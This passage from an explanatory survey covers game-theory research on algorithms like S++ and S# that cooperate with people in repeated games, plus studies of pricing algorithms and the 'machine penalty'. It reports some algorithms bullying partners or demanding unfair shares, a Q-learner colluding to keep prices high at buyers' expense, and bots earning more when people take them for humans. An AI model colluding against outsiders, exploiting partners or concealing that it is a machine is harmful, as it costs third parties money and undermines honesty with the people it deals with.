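S++ estimates each expert's potential, which is the highest average payoff the expert could reasonably be expected to earn. In Crandall's original version, a trigger strategy's potential is what the agent would get if the partner made its best response. The maximin strategy's potential is the maximin value. The learner's potential depends on its current model of the partner. An unconditional follower's potential is the payoff from its compromise if the partner might be playing the other half, and zero otherwise.

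S++ also keeps an aspiration level, which is its estimate of the average payoff it can achieve. The original version initially sets this level to the highest potential of any expert. To prune its experts, S++ considers only those whose potential is at least as high as the aspiration level.

Suppose the aspiration level in a prisoner's dilemma is 3.02 and the partner has defected in every round. The table shows some of the experts.

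| Expert | Potential | In the running at 3.02? | In the running at 2.97? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger strategy for the lopsided plan | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Trigger strategy for mutual cooperation | 3 | No | Yes |
| Trigger strategy for the plan that favours the partner | 1.5 | No | No |
| Learner facing a constant defector | 1 | No | No |
| Maximin strategy | 1 | No | No |

At 3.02, only the lopsided plan is left. The agent follows it for two rounds, defecting and then cooperating, but the partner defects both times. The agent earns 1 and then 0, an average of 0.5. After following an expert for *m* rounds, S++ updates its aspiration level:

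new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff in those rounds.

Crandall set λ to 0.99, so the new level is 0.9801 × 3.02 + 0.0199 × 0.5, or about 2.97. The agent can now choose the trigger strategy for mutual cooperation.

S++ therefore starts with experts that aim for high payoffs and considers those with lower targets only after the first ones have fallen short. This can take up a large part of a short game. If the aspiration level started at 4 and the agent then earned 1 point per round, the level would take 41 rounds to fall below 3. With a λ of 0.9 it would take only four rounds, but three rounds of being exploited would then lower the level from 3 to about 2.2.

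### When does S++ stay with an expert?

To choose among the remaining experts, S++ uses a satisficing rule, which accepts a result that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. If the current expert's average payoff is at least as high as the aspiration level, S++ keeps it. Otherwise, the probability of keeping it is

(average payoff ÷ aspiration level)ᵐ,

and if S++ doesn't keep it, it picks at random from the experts still in the running. In the original version, S++ follows an expert until an outcome repeats, which in a game with two moves per player usually takes between one and four rounds.

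In the example, the probability of keeping the lopsided plan is (0.5 ÷ 2.97)², or about 3%. Suppose S++ picks the trigger strategy for mutual cooperation next, and the partner cooperates. The agent earns 3, which is above 2.97, so S++ keeps this expert. Further cooperation raises the aspiration level towards 3 but never past it. S++ therefore stays with the expert for as long as both players cooperate, even though one that targets a higher payoff is still eligible.

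Crandall and colleagues call this tendency loyalty. The random moves of a Q-learner or Exp3 can look like betrayals to a partner, but S++ doesn't experiment while it is satisfied.

A partner's mistake can disrupt this arrangement. Suppose the aspiration level is 3 and a cooperating partner defects once, then goes back to cooperating. The agent earns 0, then 5 while it punishes the partner, then 3 when both cooperate again. Its average over the three rounds is 2.67, and its aspiration level drops to 2.99. The agent keeps the expert with probability (2.67 ÷ 2.99)³, or about 71%. Otherwise S++ picks again and may choose the lopsided plan.

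Crandall added two overrides. First, S++ follows the learner if the learner is eligible and has earned at least as much per round as any other eligible expert. Second, S++ plays only the maximin strategy if the agent's total payoff falls too far behind what the maximin value would have given it. Crandall's limit is 500 points when rescaled to the 5-3-1-0 game, and an agent can fall behind by at most 1 point per round. The second override therefore guarantees safety in the long run but can't help in the first 500 rounds, which is more than most people would play.

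### How much does pruning help?

Crandall tested the pruning rule and the overrides by adding them to four existing expert algorithms: EEE, Exp3, UCB1 (another algorithm with regret guarantees) and S, which uses the satisficing rule without pruning. S with these additions is called S++. Each algorithm played ten games with each of twelve programs, including fixed rules, learners and other expert algorithms.

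All four algorithms improved substantially. After 1,000 rounds, each improved algorithm's average disappointment was below 0.05, with payoffs ranging from 0 to 1. The overrides usually made only a small difference, so most of the benefit came from pruning. According to Crandall, pruning helps because an algorithm without it spends the early rounds trying one poor expert after another. This loses points and makes the agent's behaviour so erratic that a partner can't learn to coordinate with it.

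EEE did better without pruning in the first 100 rounds against Bully. The best reply to Bully is to give in, but many of the experts that give in have low potentials. An agent that prunes has to receive disappointing payoffs for many rounds before it considers them.

Crandall also proved a limited guarantee for a slightly different version of the rule, which compares potentials with the lowest aspiration level so far. If S++ never underestimates an expert's potential, then either the agent eventually averages at least the best expert's potential, or that expert becomes a candidate for selection and remains one. The agent may still not choose that expert. The guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the version Crandall tested, which uses the current aspiration level, but the two versions gave similar results in practice. Loftin and Oliehoek showed that no algorithm can guarantee success with every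 partner.

### Trying strategies one after another

Manipulator, an algorithm based on work by Powers and Shoham, also combines several strategies but uses them in a fixed order. In Crandall's version, it plays a leader strategy, either Bully or Godfather, for the first 150 rounds. If its payoffs later fall below the expected level, it switches to a learning algorithm that searches for the best response. After round 300, if its average payoff drops clearly below the maximin value, it plays the maximin strategy for the rest of the game.

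In a 50-round game with a person, Manipulator would never get past its first strategy, so the version that starts with Bully would play Bully throughout. A designer could shorten the stages, but Manipulator could still offer only one compromise before it started to follow.

That is a serious weakness if the agent misjudges what its partner wants. Crandall ran tournaments with eight algorithms in 50 randomly generated games, first with accurate information and then with random errors in each player's estimates of the other's payoffs. With accurate information, Godfather and the version of Manipulator that starts with it earned the most over the first 100 rounds, and S++ was not significantly behind. By 1,000 rounds, S++ and the pruned version of EEE were ahead of the other six.

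When the agent's estimates of its partner's payoffs contained errors, the payoffs of Bully, Godfather and both versions of Manipulator fell substantially, while those of S++ and the pruned EEE hardly changed. A leader strategy based on a wrong estimate may offer something the partner has no reason to accept. S++ can try other compromises and return to an expert it has dropped. Tolerating such errors matters with people because an agent will rarely know exactly how much they value each outcome.

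### Twenty-five algorithms in 144 games

The 2018 comparison by Crandall and colleagues is the broadest test of these methods. It covers all 144 types of game in which two players have two moves each and neither is indifferent between any two outcomes. Each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 combinations, but each type appears four times among them because swapping the names of either player's two moves doesn't change the game.

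The 25 algorithms played these games for 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. Crandall and colleagues ranked them on six measures at each length:

- average payoff over all games and partners
- the share of partners with whom the algorithm earned more than any other algorithm did
- the worst relative result with any partner
- how common the algorithm became in a simulation of evolution over 10,000 generations
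- results in two kinds of elimination tournament, which count as two measures

S++ came first in 15 of these 18 rankings and second in the other three, behind fictitious play once and Bully twice. The table includes only some of the algorithms. M-Qubed and GIGA-WoLF are learning algorithms, and GIGA-WoLF minimizes regret.

| Algorithm | Average payoff, 100 rounds | Average payoff, 1,000 rounds | Average payoff, 50,000 rounds | Mean of all 18 ranks |
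|---|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Manipulator | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Bully | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Fictitious play | 2 | 8 | 14 | 8.1 |
| EEE | 11 | 8 | 7 | 9.1 |
| M-Qubed | 14 | 20 | 4 | 13.2 |
| Q-learning | 17 | 17 | 7 | 14.4 |
| Generalized tit-for-tat (Godfather) | 11 | 14 | 22 | 15.3 |
| Exp3 | 19 | 23 | 11 | 17.2 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 9 | 17 | 24 | 17.6 |
| GIGA-WoLF | 14 | 19 | 23 | 18.1 |
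| Random moves | 24 | 25 | 25 | 24.4 |

Generalized tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift fell in the rankings as the games got longer because they don't adapt to their partners. A fixed rule can fall in rank without earning less, because learning algorithms overtake it. The no-regret algorithms did poorly overall, but Exp3 ranked sixth in the longest games when algorithms were ranked by their worst result, because its protection against hostile partners had time to work.

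Some algorithms were entered twice, once with the full set of experts and once with a simpler set. Comparing their mean ranks helps separate the effect of having good experts from the effect of choosing well among them.

| Selection rule | Full set of experts | Simpler set |
|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| EEE | 9.1 | 15.7 |
| Exp3 | 17.2 | 20.9 |

Better experts improved S++, EEE and Exp3, but the selection rule seems to matter even more, since S++ with the simpler set of experts ranked higher than EEE or Exp3 with the full set. S, which lacks the pruning rule, had a mean rank of 6.4.

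### What can such a tournament show?

The comparison is good evidence that S++ adapts to many kinds of program in many kinds of game, but weaker evidence of how large its advantage is, because ranks don't show how far apart the algorithms are. Crandall mentions an earlier comparison of 16 algorithms in random games in which the best and worst averages differed by only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. That difference would be 0.35 points per round in the 5-3-1-0 game.

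The ranks also depend on which other programs took part. Several entries were closely related to S++, which Crandall designed, and no entrant was a person. The simulation of evolution and the elimination tournaments partly address this by changing the mix of partners, but all the partners still come from the same 25 programs.

The choice of games matters just as much. The prisoner's dilemma is only one of the 144 types, so generalized tit-for-tat's low rank is weak evidence of how well it does in that game. An agent that will mostly face social dilemmas might do better with a strategy specialized for them. The classification also ignores the size of the payoffs. In the experiments by Dal Bó and Fréchette described earlier, the reward for mutual cooperation strongly affected how often people cooperated, even though every version of the game belonged to the same type.

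The rankings also depend on game length. As games lengthened from 100 to 50,000 rounds, fictitious play fell from second to fourteenth in average payoff, and M-Qubed rose from fourteenth to fourth. Even the shortest games, at 100 rounds, were about twice as long as the ones people played in the same research, and the ranking could differ again at 20 rounds.

Finally, the tournament scores agents by how much they earn, regardless of how. In Chicken, S++ first tries to bully even a copy of itself, and turns to fair compromises only when this fails. It keeps bullying MBRL-2, a learning algorithm that gives in, and this counts as a success in the tournament. When its partner is Bully, S++ learns to give in, so a partner who insists on an unfair share can exploit it.

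An agent that opens with an unfair demand loses little if its partner is a program that soon adapts. A person may be slower to forgive the demand, and a person who plays grim trigger will never forgive it.

### Checking each strategy's assumptions

S++ judges an expert mainly by its potential and its recent payoffs. Pedersen and Crandall (2023), in *AlegAATr the Bandit*, add a third kind of evidence, which is whether the assumptions behind a strategy seem to hold. A strategy that punishes defection, for example, assumes that the partner is willing to cooperate and will respond to punishment. Their algorithm, AlegAATr, uses small programs called checkers to score such assumptions from 0 (false) to 1 (true) as the game goes on. It then predicts

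expected payoff = correction × payoff if the assumptions hold,

and follows the strategy with the highest prediction. It learns the corrections before the game by practising with many simulated partners. In the 5-3-1-0 game, a strategy that aims at mutual cooperation promises 3 points per round. If the checkers suggest that the partner ignores punishment, and such partners reduced the strategy's payoff to 40% of its promise in practice, the prediction falls to 1.2.

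Pedersen and Crandall describe how AlegAATr played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. With a copy of itself, it cooperated at first. Around round 6, it predicted from the partner's record of cooperation that bullying would earn a higher payoff, so it defected. When the copy retaliated, AlegAATr returned to the cooperative strategy for the rest of the game. With a partner that always defected at first, it mostly defected but occasionally cooperated to invite the partner to do the same. When this partner switched to a cooperative strategy in round 11, AlegAATr responded almost immediately.

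AlegAATr detects a change in its partner faster than S++ does, but it is less loyal, since it tested a partner who had done nothing wrong. A second version cooperates for the first two rounds to signal that it is willing to cooperate, and it considers switching strategies only every two rounds so that the partner has time to adapt.

In 50-round simulations of five games, the second version earned more than S++ with every group of partners. The difference was 0.20 on the normalized scale when it played partners from its training, but only 0.09 with unfamiliar fixed strategies and 0.03 with other learning algorithms. With the unfamiliar strategies, it did no better than an algorithm that estimates which strategy the partner is using and plays the best response to it. Much of AlegAATr's advantage over S++ therefore seems to depend on practice with similar partners.

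Pedersen and Crandall also had 33 people each play eight 20-round games of the Block Dilemma, in which a round consists of several moves. They suggested to ten participants that bullying might earn them more money, and to ten others that cooperating might. When playing with people, AlegAATr earned significantly more than EEE, but its advantage over S++ could easily be due to chance.

The checkers take work to write, and a designer may overlook an important assumption. *Automated Feature Engineering for Contextual Bandits via AATention Transfer Learning* (Pedersen and Crandall, 2025) explores a way to generate the checkers' scores automatically.

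### Training a network to choose

A neural network can also learn which strategy to choose, but the usual training method tends to produce an agent that always makes the same choice. *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems* (Pedersen and Crandall, 2026) compares two ways to train Q-learning networks. In ordinary training, the network usually picks the strategy it currently rates highest and picks at random up to 10% of the time, so once it starts to favour one strategy, it collects little evidence about the others. In the alternative, REGAETune, the agent first chooses only at random, and a network learns from the results. The agent then always chooses the strategy that network rates highest, and the final network learns from the new results.

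Pedersen and Crandall scored each network on how well it did with uncooperative partners and with cooperative ones. A network's adaptability is the lower of the two scores. The uncooperative partner always defected, and the cooperative partners were tit-for-tat and a copy of the agent. In each round of their 30-round prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and −1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −3.

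The table gives some of the results. The last two rows show two fixed rules scored the same way. For the trained networks, adaptability is an average over 30 training runs, so it can be lower than both average scores beside it.

| Agent | Uncooperative partner | Cooperative partners | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no checkers | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| REGAETune, no checkers | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
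| REGAETune, with checkers | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| AlegAATr | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Always defect (calculated) | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Tit-for-tat (calculated) | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Without checkers, ordinary training produced an agent that almost always defected. REGAETune did much better, but plain tit-for-tat would have beaten every trained agent. Tit-for-tat loses 2 points in the first round with a defector and nothing after that. One of the three strategies the networks could choose was similar to tit-for-tat, so an agent had little to gain here from switching strategies.

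Switching is more useful in their version of the Stag Hunt, where three hunters move around a grid and need one another to catch the stag. Two of the available strategies always pursue the stag and two always pursue the hare, so no single strategy suits both kinds of partner. Of the 90 networks with ordinary training, 49 always chose the stag and 41 always chose the hare. Adaptability was 0.07 to 0.13 with ordinary training and 0.19 to 0.29 with REGAETune. Averaged over these two games and a ten-player game about popularity, it was 0.19 with ordinary training and 0.42 with REGAETune. The choice of network inputs, including whether to provide the checkers' scores, made a much smaller difference.

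Seven people also played 21 rounds of the grid game under the same test conditions and scored 0.05. Most said afterwards that they had gone for the stag every time. Unlike the networks, they had not practiced beforehand, and seven people are too few to show how people usually play this game.

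## Does a strong learning algorithm also cooperate with people?

S++ led most of the rankings in the comparison of 25 algorithms, but it was much less successful with people. Crandall and colleagues paired it with people in four repeated games, and these pairs reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. The people didn't know who their partners were, and they cooperated about as rarely with one another.

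An earlier paper, *Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014), drew a more favorable conclusion from an experiment with the same design, and possibly the same data. In it, 58 people, almost all graduate students and postdocs, played four games for 50 to 57 rounds each. Each participant played with another person, with S++, with an older kind of learning algorithm and with a program similar to tit-for-tat, without knowing which was which. The games were the prisoner's dilemma (with the 5-3-1-0 payoffs divided by five), Chicken and two less familiar games. In one of these, Shapley's game, players who move at random average 1/3 of a point per round, while players who take turns winning average 1/2.

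When playing with people, S++ earned about as much as people did, and the older algorithm earned less. Two copies of S++ earned more than two people did, except in Chicken, where the copies sometimes took more than 50 rounds to settle on a fair outcome because of early bullying. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues concluded that algorithms were catching up with people in such games. But matching people is a low standard in games where people mostly fail to cooperate.

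### How S# sends and uses messages

The participants in these experiments couldn't talk to their partners. Cheap talk doesn't change the payoffs, so a promise to cooperate doesn't make defection less profitable in a single prisoner's dilemma. But a repeated game has many equilibria, and a message can show which one a player is aiming for. Without messages, someone who meets S++'s lopsided plan sees it defect, cooperate and defect again, which could be a demand or random play.

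Crandall and colleagues therefore extended S++ into S#, which can send and use messages. Each expert in S++ follows a plan that is easy to put into words, whereas a Q-learner's table of estimates would mean little to a person. Crandall and colleagues gave each expert a finite-state machine, which lists the situations the expert can be in, the rules for moving between them, and a type of message for each move. The table shows how this works for a trigger strategy.

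| Event | Message |
|---|---|
| S# starts to follow the strategy | Proposes a plan and threatens to punish any departure from it |
| The partner follows the plan | Praises the partner |
| The partner departs from the plan | Complains |
| The partner has gained by departing from it | Announces punishment |
| Punishment lowers the partner's payoff | Expresses pleasure |
| The punishment is over | Forgives the partner and proposes the plan again |

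S# bases its messages on the strategy it is following, so it usually does what it has proposed. If a partner keeps ignoring its proposals, S# stops sending messages. Crandall and colleagues added this rule because people use silence as punishment, and because a player who always reveals its plans is easier to exploit.

S# also uses the partner's latest proposal to narrow its choice of experts. An expert must have a potential at least as high as the aspiration level, as in S++, and must also aim at the outcome the partner proposed. Suppose the partner in a 5-3-1-0 game proposes mutual cooperation. If the aspiration level is 2.97, S# considers only experts that aim at mutual cooperation. If the level is 3.02, none of those experts qualifies, so S# ignores the proposal and chooses as S++ would until the level falls to 3.

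A dishonest partner could propose mutual cooperation in every round and then defect. S# limits the damage by considering a partner's proposals less often as the partner breaks more of them.

### What happened when people played with S#?

Crandall and colleagues ran three studies with a total of 220 participants and 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and the Alternator Game, in which the players do best by taking turns. Each participant played through a computer that hid whether the partner was a person or the algorithm S#. In some games, both players could choose messages from a fixed list at the start of each round.

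Messages roughly doubled the rate of mutual cooperation between two people and between a person and S#. They also helped pairs start cooperating sooner. Two copies of S# did better still, and even without messages they cooperated about as often as people who could send them.

Participants rated S# and human partners about equally for intelligence, clarity of intentions and usefulness of messages. They were also about as likely to think S# was human as to think a real person was. This last result is less impressive because the people had to choose from the same list of phrases as S#. Crandall and colleagues also measured how fast people began to cooperate from only 36 pairs of each kind, spread over three games, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences between S# and human partners.

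Messages also helped in a more complicated game, the Block Game. Two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three, and they lose points if their blocks don't form a valid set. According to the preprint by Crandall and colleagues, the players can settle for 18 points each, or one can take the best set for 40 points and leave the other with 10. If they alternate who gets the best set, both average 25. An early version of S# earned substantially more with people when it could send them messages, even though it ignored the messages they sent.

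Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did partly because S# rarely abandons cooperation once it has begun. Many people did abandon it, and they almost always lost points as a result. A sizable share of people also broke promises made in their messages. Crandall and colleagues estimated that if nobody had done either of these things, pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S#. The estimate assumes that nothing else about people's play would have changed, but a person whose partner never broke a promise might well have played differently.

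But cheap talk doesn't always help people cooperate. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Aréchar, Dreber and colleagues studied people who could send messages in repeated games where some moves went wrong at random. Communication increased cooperation when the rewards for cooperating were high, but when they were low, it didn't help at first.

### Which messages help?

S# sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, while people sent more praise. In *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games*, Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues (2018) tested whether this difference in tone matters. They gave S# four styles of communication. One followed the advice of Dale Carnegie, who wrote a famous self-help book about getting on with people. Another was matter-of-fact, like Spock in *Star Trek*, and a third was insulting, like the bully Biff in *Back to the Future*. In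 the fourth, S# sent no messages but still took its partner's proposals into account.

| Style | When it accepts a proposal | When the partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie | Compliments the partner on a good idea | Calls the defection understandable but unprofitable in the long run |
| Spock | "I accept your proposal." | "that was not what I expected." |
| Biff | "even u managed to see the obvious." | Calls the partner a "selfish traitor" |
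| Silent | Nothing | Nothing |

Oudah and colleagues also built EEE#, which adds the same message system to EEE, the expert algorithm that mostly follows whichever strategy has earned the most so far. Half of the 96 participants played with S# and half with EEE#. Each person played four games of 50 rounds, with a different style in each game, and could write almost anything to the partner except questions or hints about identity.

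The games were the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken, the Alternator Game and Endless. In the Alternator Game, one outcome gives the players 100 and 40 points and another gives them 40 and 100, so taking turns earns each an average of 70. If both try for their own preferred outcome in the same round, both get nothing. In Endless, whatever the players do, one of them would earn more by switching moves, so they can't settle into a stable pattern by best responses alone.

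Oudah and colleagues measured how often people cooperated, how much the algorithm earned, how people rated its character, and whether they wanted to play with it again. The silent versions got less cooperation and earned less than each of the three talking styles, including the insulting one. The Carnegie and Spock styles did about equally well on every measure, so avoiding insults seems to matter more than adding compliments.

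The algorithm's behavior also mattered. After a person exploited it, S# retaliated in the next round 76% of the time, compared with 27% for EEE#. In all three talking styles, S# earned more than EEE#, but people earned less with S#. Yet when S# used the Carnegie or Spock style, people didn't rate it significantly lower than EEE# or show less interest in playing with it again, so a partner's popularity is a poor guide to how much people earn with it.

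In a second study, 48 people played with the Carnegie version of S# and with three weaker versions that couldn't propose plans or understand their partners' proposals. The full version did best on all four measures. Without plans, the Carnegie version was better liked than the insulting version, but it did no better than the silent version on any measure. Most of the benefit of S#'s messages therefore seems to come from plans. The study doesn't separate the effect of proposing plans from the effect of understanding them, but the early version of S# in the Block Game did well by only sending messages.

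### Do people prefer a safer plan?

S# looks for plans with high payoffs, but people also care about risk. Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, examined this difference in the Block Dilemma, a version of the Block Game played for real money. The players can share the blocks safely for a modest payoff, or take turns getting the best set and earn more.

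The points from the Block Game help explain the risk. Suppose one player lets the other have the best set, and so gets 10 points instead of the 18 they could each have had. In the next round, the generous player gets 40 points if the other player returns the favour and another 10 if not. Over two rounds, the safe plan of taking 18 points each time earns 36. Generosity earns an expected 20 + 30*p*, where *p* is the chance that the other player returns the favour, so it earns more only if *p* is above about 53%.

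In the first of four studies, 20 pairs of people played 15 rounds. Ten pairs could talk freely, and many of them took turns getting the best set. None of the ten pairs who couldn't communicate took turns, and they usually chose the safe plan.

One conversation shows how talk can support a threat. A player who had discussed taking turns kept taking the best set anyway. The partner wondered aloud whether retaliation would be a good strategy, and in the next round made sure neither got a valid set. The first player then gave in, and the two took turns for the rest of the game.

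Whiting and colleagues also simulated 40 pairs of S# agents that could exchange messages and 40 that couldn't. Many pairs learned to take turns even without messages, and hardly any chose the safe plan. S#'s aspiration level starts too high for the safe plan to qualify, so S# usually first tries to bully its partner or take turns.

These habits clashed when 45 people played with a robot arm controlled by S#. The robot had a screen for a face and could propose plans aloud. In some conditions, Whiting and colleagues switched off its proposals, its expressions of feeling, or both. In every condition, people could speak to it by choosing from a list of phrases, and S# could use their proposals.

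| Pair | Communication | Person's average per round | Partner's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | None | $0.67 | $0.67 |
| Two people | Free conversation | $1.08 | $1.08 |
| Person and robot | Robot doesn't propose plans | $0.46 | $0.76 |
| Person and robot | Robot proposes plans | $0.76 | $1.04 |

The pairs cooperated in about a quarter of rounds when the robot sent no signals, and more than twice as often in the other three conditions. Of the 28 people who discussed taking turns with a robot that sent some kind of signal, 23 eventually took turns. Only three of the eight who proposed it to a robot with no signals succeeded. Some of the others refused to give up the best set when it was the robot's turn, and one tried to carry out the plan while the robot tried to bully.

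Expressions of feeling raised cooperation even when the robot didn't propose plans. This seems to contradict Oudah and colleagues' result that friendly messages without plans were no better than silence. The results may differ because the robot could still act on people's proposals, while the algorithms without plans in their study couldn't. The robot's face and physical presence may also have helped.

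The robot often asked for more than its share. In 12 of the 22 games in which it could propose plans, it proposed that it should always get the best set, whereas people made the same demand for themselves in four. Across all conditions, the robot averaged $0.90 per round and its human partners averaged $0.61.

People might also have cooperated less because their partner was visibly a robot. To test this, the last study had a human assistant sit opposite each of ten participants and secretly follow S#'s choice of blocks. Neither player could communicate. The results were similar to those with the silent robot, and the participants earned about half as much as people had earned with a real human partner. Fights, in which both players lose money, were significantly more common than between two people, but the drop in cooperation was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.087). With ten games in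 each group, this is tentative evidence that S#'s strategy was the main cause of the poor results.

Whiting and colleagues recommend that algorithms weigh risk and fairness as well as payoffs. An agent that can't send messages could start with the safe plan and try taking turns only after its partner has shown some goodwill. That would sometimes delay the better outcome, but two people who couldn't talk never reached it.

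### When cooperation harms outsiders

Cooperation between two players can be bad for everyone else. If sellers agree, openly or tacitly, to keep their prices high, each earns more and their customers pay more. Economists call this collusion, and they have run experiments to test whether pricing algorithms make it more common.

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) studies small markets with 60 simulated buyers, who will each pay up to 4 and buy from the cheapest seller. Sellers tied for the lowest price share the buyers equally. If two sellers both charge 4, each earns 120 per round. If one drops to 3, that seller earns 180 and the other earns nothing. If both charge 1, they earn 30 each. After each round, there is a 95% chance that the game continues.

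Werner trained Q-learners against one another in simulations and selected one for the experiment, where it no longer learned. It charges 4 if all sellers charged the same price in the previous round, either 4 or 1, and otherwise it charges 1. This is a version of win-stay lose-shift, which Kasberger and colleagues also often found among Q-learners. The experiment had 313 participants, who knew which sellers used the algorithm. The table gives the average price buyers paid.

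| Number of algorithms | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two | 3.97 | 2.48 |
| Three | – | 2.26 |

In markets with two sellers, the algorithm colluded almost perfectly with a copy of itself, but a person and an algorithm colluded about as well as two people. Buyers were about 89 points per round worse off with two algorithms than with two people. In markets with three sellers, a single algorithm seems to have lowered prices, although the effect was not quite significant at the 5% level. Groups of three people got better at colluding with practice, raising their average price from 1.57 in their first game to 2.40 in their third, by which time they colluded about as well as three algorithms.

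A more forgiving rule can have the opposite effect with three sellers. Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, had 309 people play a game in which each seller chose a high price of 100 or a low price of 60. In some markets, an algorithm replaced one of the three people. The algorithm chose the high price in the first round. After that, its probability of choosing the high price equaled the share of its two rivals that had done so in the previous round.

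| What participants knew | High prices with three people | High prices with two people and the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| There was a 50% chance of an algorithm | 19% | 34% |
| Whether there was an algorithm | 26% | 28% |

The algorithm significantly increased the share of high prices overall, but the small difference in the second row could be due to chance. If one rival cut its price, this algorithm still had a 50% chance of choosing the high price next. Werner's algorithm would have charged the low price until all three sellers charged it, which may be why it didn't encourage collusion.

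All sellers tended to earn more in markets with the algorithm, but the two human sellers earned significantly more than the seller that used it. A company would therefore prefer that a competitor adopt the algorithm first, although buyers pay more whichever company does.

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, let people decide whether to use an algorithm. They used Werner's two-seller market and the same algorithm, with 300 participants who each played five games. A third set their own prices, a third could hand over all decisions to the algorithm for a whole game, and the rest could ask it for recommendations and override them. Between 45% and 86% of participants used the algorithm, depending on the game and the version, but fewer used it as they gained experience. By the last game, prices were significantly lower in both versions with the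 algorithm than in markets without it.

One reason was that people undercut the algorithm, even though this earned them less in the long run. Suppose a person charges 3 while the algorithm charges 4, and both charge 1 in the next round. The algorithm then returns to 4, and the person can undercut it again. The person earns 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, averaging 105 instead of the 120 from steady collusion. The algorithm's owner earns 0 and 30, averaging 15, and so has good reason to stop using it. Buyers pay an average of 2 instead of 4.

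## Do people cooperate less when they know the partner is a machine?

Many of the people who played with S++ and S# didn't know whether their partner was a person or a program. Outside a laboratory, people often will know, and many experiments have found that they cooperate less when they know their partner is a machine. Researchers call this drop the machine penalty. To measure it, they have to separate the effect of what people believe about their partner from the effect of how the partner plays.

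### True and false labels

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, tested this with 698 online workers from the United States and Canada. Each played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either another person or S++. The researchers told about half of them the truth about their partner and lied to the rest.

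| | Told that the partner was a person | Told that the partner was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was a person | 170 participants | 180 participants |
| Partner was S++ | 160 participants | 188 participants |

People who played with S++ cooperated 46% of the time, whatever they had been told, compared with 41% for those who played with a person. These figures count only the participants' own moves, so they can't be compared with the rates of mutual cooperation in the previous section. The gap opened during the game, because cooperation between two people declined while people's cooperation with S++ stayed roughly constant.

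People cooperated about 10 percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, whether or not it was. S++ therefore did best when people took it for a person. When they knew it was a bot, it lost its whole advantage and did worse than a partner they knew was human. It caught up late in the game, but only because cooperation between people had fallen so far. An agent that discloses that it is a machine loses some cooperation, which is the conflict between transparency and efficiency in the paper's title.

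The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second. The regression results imply that people's odds of cooperating in round 2 were about 1.6 times as high if they thought their partner was human, after allowing for the partner's first move. That first move mattered more than the label, as the odds were about 2.7 times as high if the partner had cooperated in round 1.

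S++ may have made the problem worse by adapting. Its aspiration level started at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and fell as people defected. It fell further when people knew they were playing a bot. As the level falls, S++ becomes less likely to aim for mutual cooperation, so people's early reluctance to cooperate can lead it to accept lower payoffs.

### Less guilt about exploiting a machine

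People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and feel free to take advantage of it. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues tested these explanations in *Algorithm exploitation* (2021). They used one-shot games because in a repeated game people also have to think about how the partner will react later. In the first four of their nine experiments, about 1,000 Americans played with either a person or an AI agent that cooperated as often as people did.

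In their version of the trust game, the first player can either end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
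| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, but in the first three games they cooperated significantly less with it. Fear that the partner will defect can't explain the result in the trust game, because the second player already knows that the first has cooperated. A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain the pattern well either, because few people defected in the Stag Hunt, where a player who defects against a cooperator finishes ahead of the partner but earns 50 points instead of 100.

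In another game, the AI or the other person took a risk that could only benefit the participant. When participants then had the chance to repay this kindness, 43% did so if their partner was a person and 22% if it was an AI. Those who kept everything felt less guilty if their partner was an AI.

The pattern differs between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared the Americans with 600 people in Japan who played the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma once. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated 42% of the time with an AI and 41% with a person. In the trust game, 56% of Japanese second players repaid an AI and 66% repaid a person, a difference that could be due to chance. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared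 with 0.7 for the Americans. This fits the guilt explanation, but participants rated their guilt after choosing, so guilt may not have guided their choices.

Guilt should matter less in a repeated game. In a single round of the trust game, conscience is the second player's main reason to repay the first. If the same two players meet again, the first can retaliate, so even a player who feels no guilt has a reason to cooperate. A lack of guilt toward machines therefore can't easily explain the whole drop in cooperation in the 50-round games with S++.

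### Who gets the machine's money?

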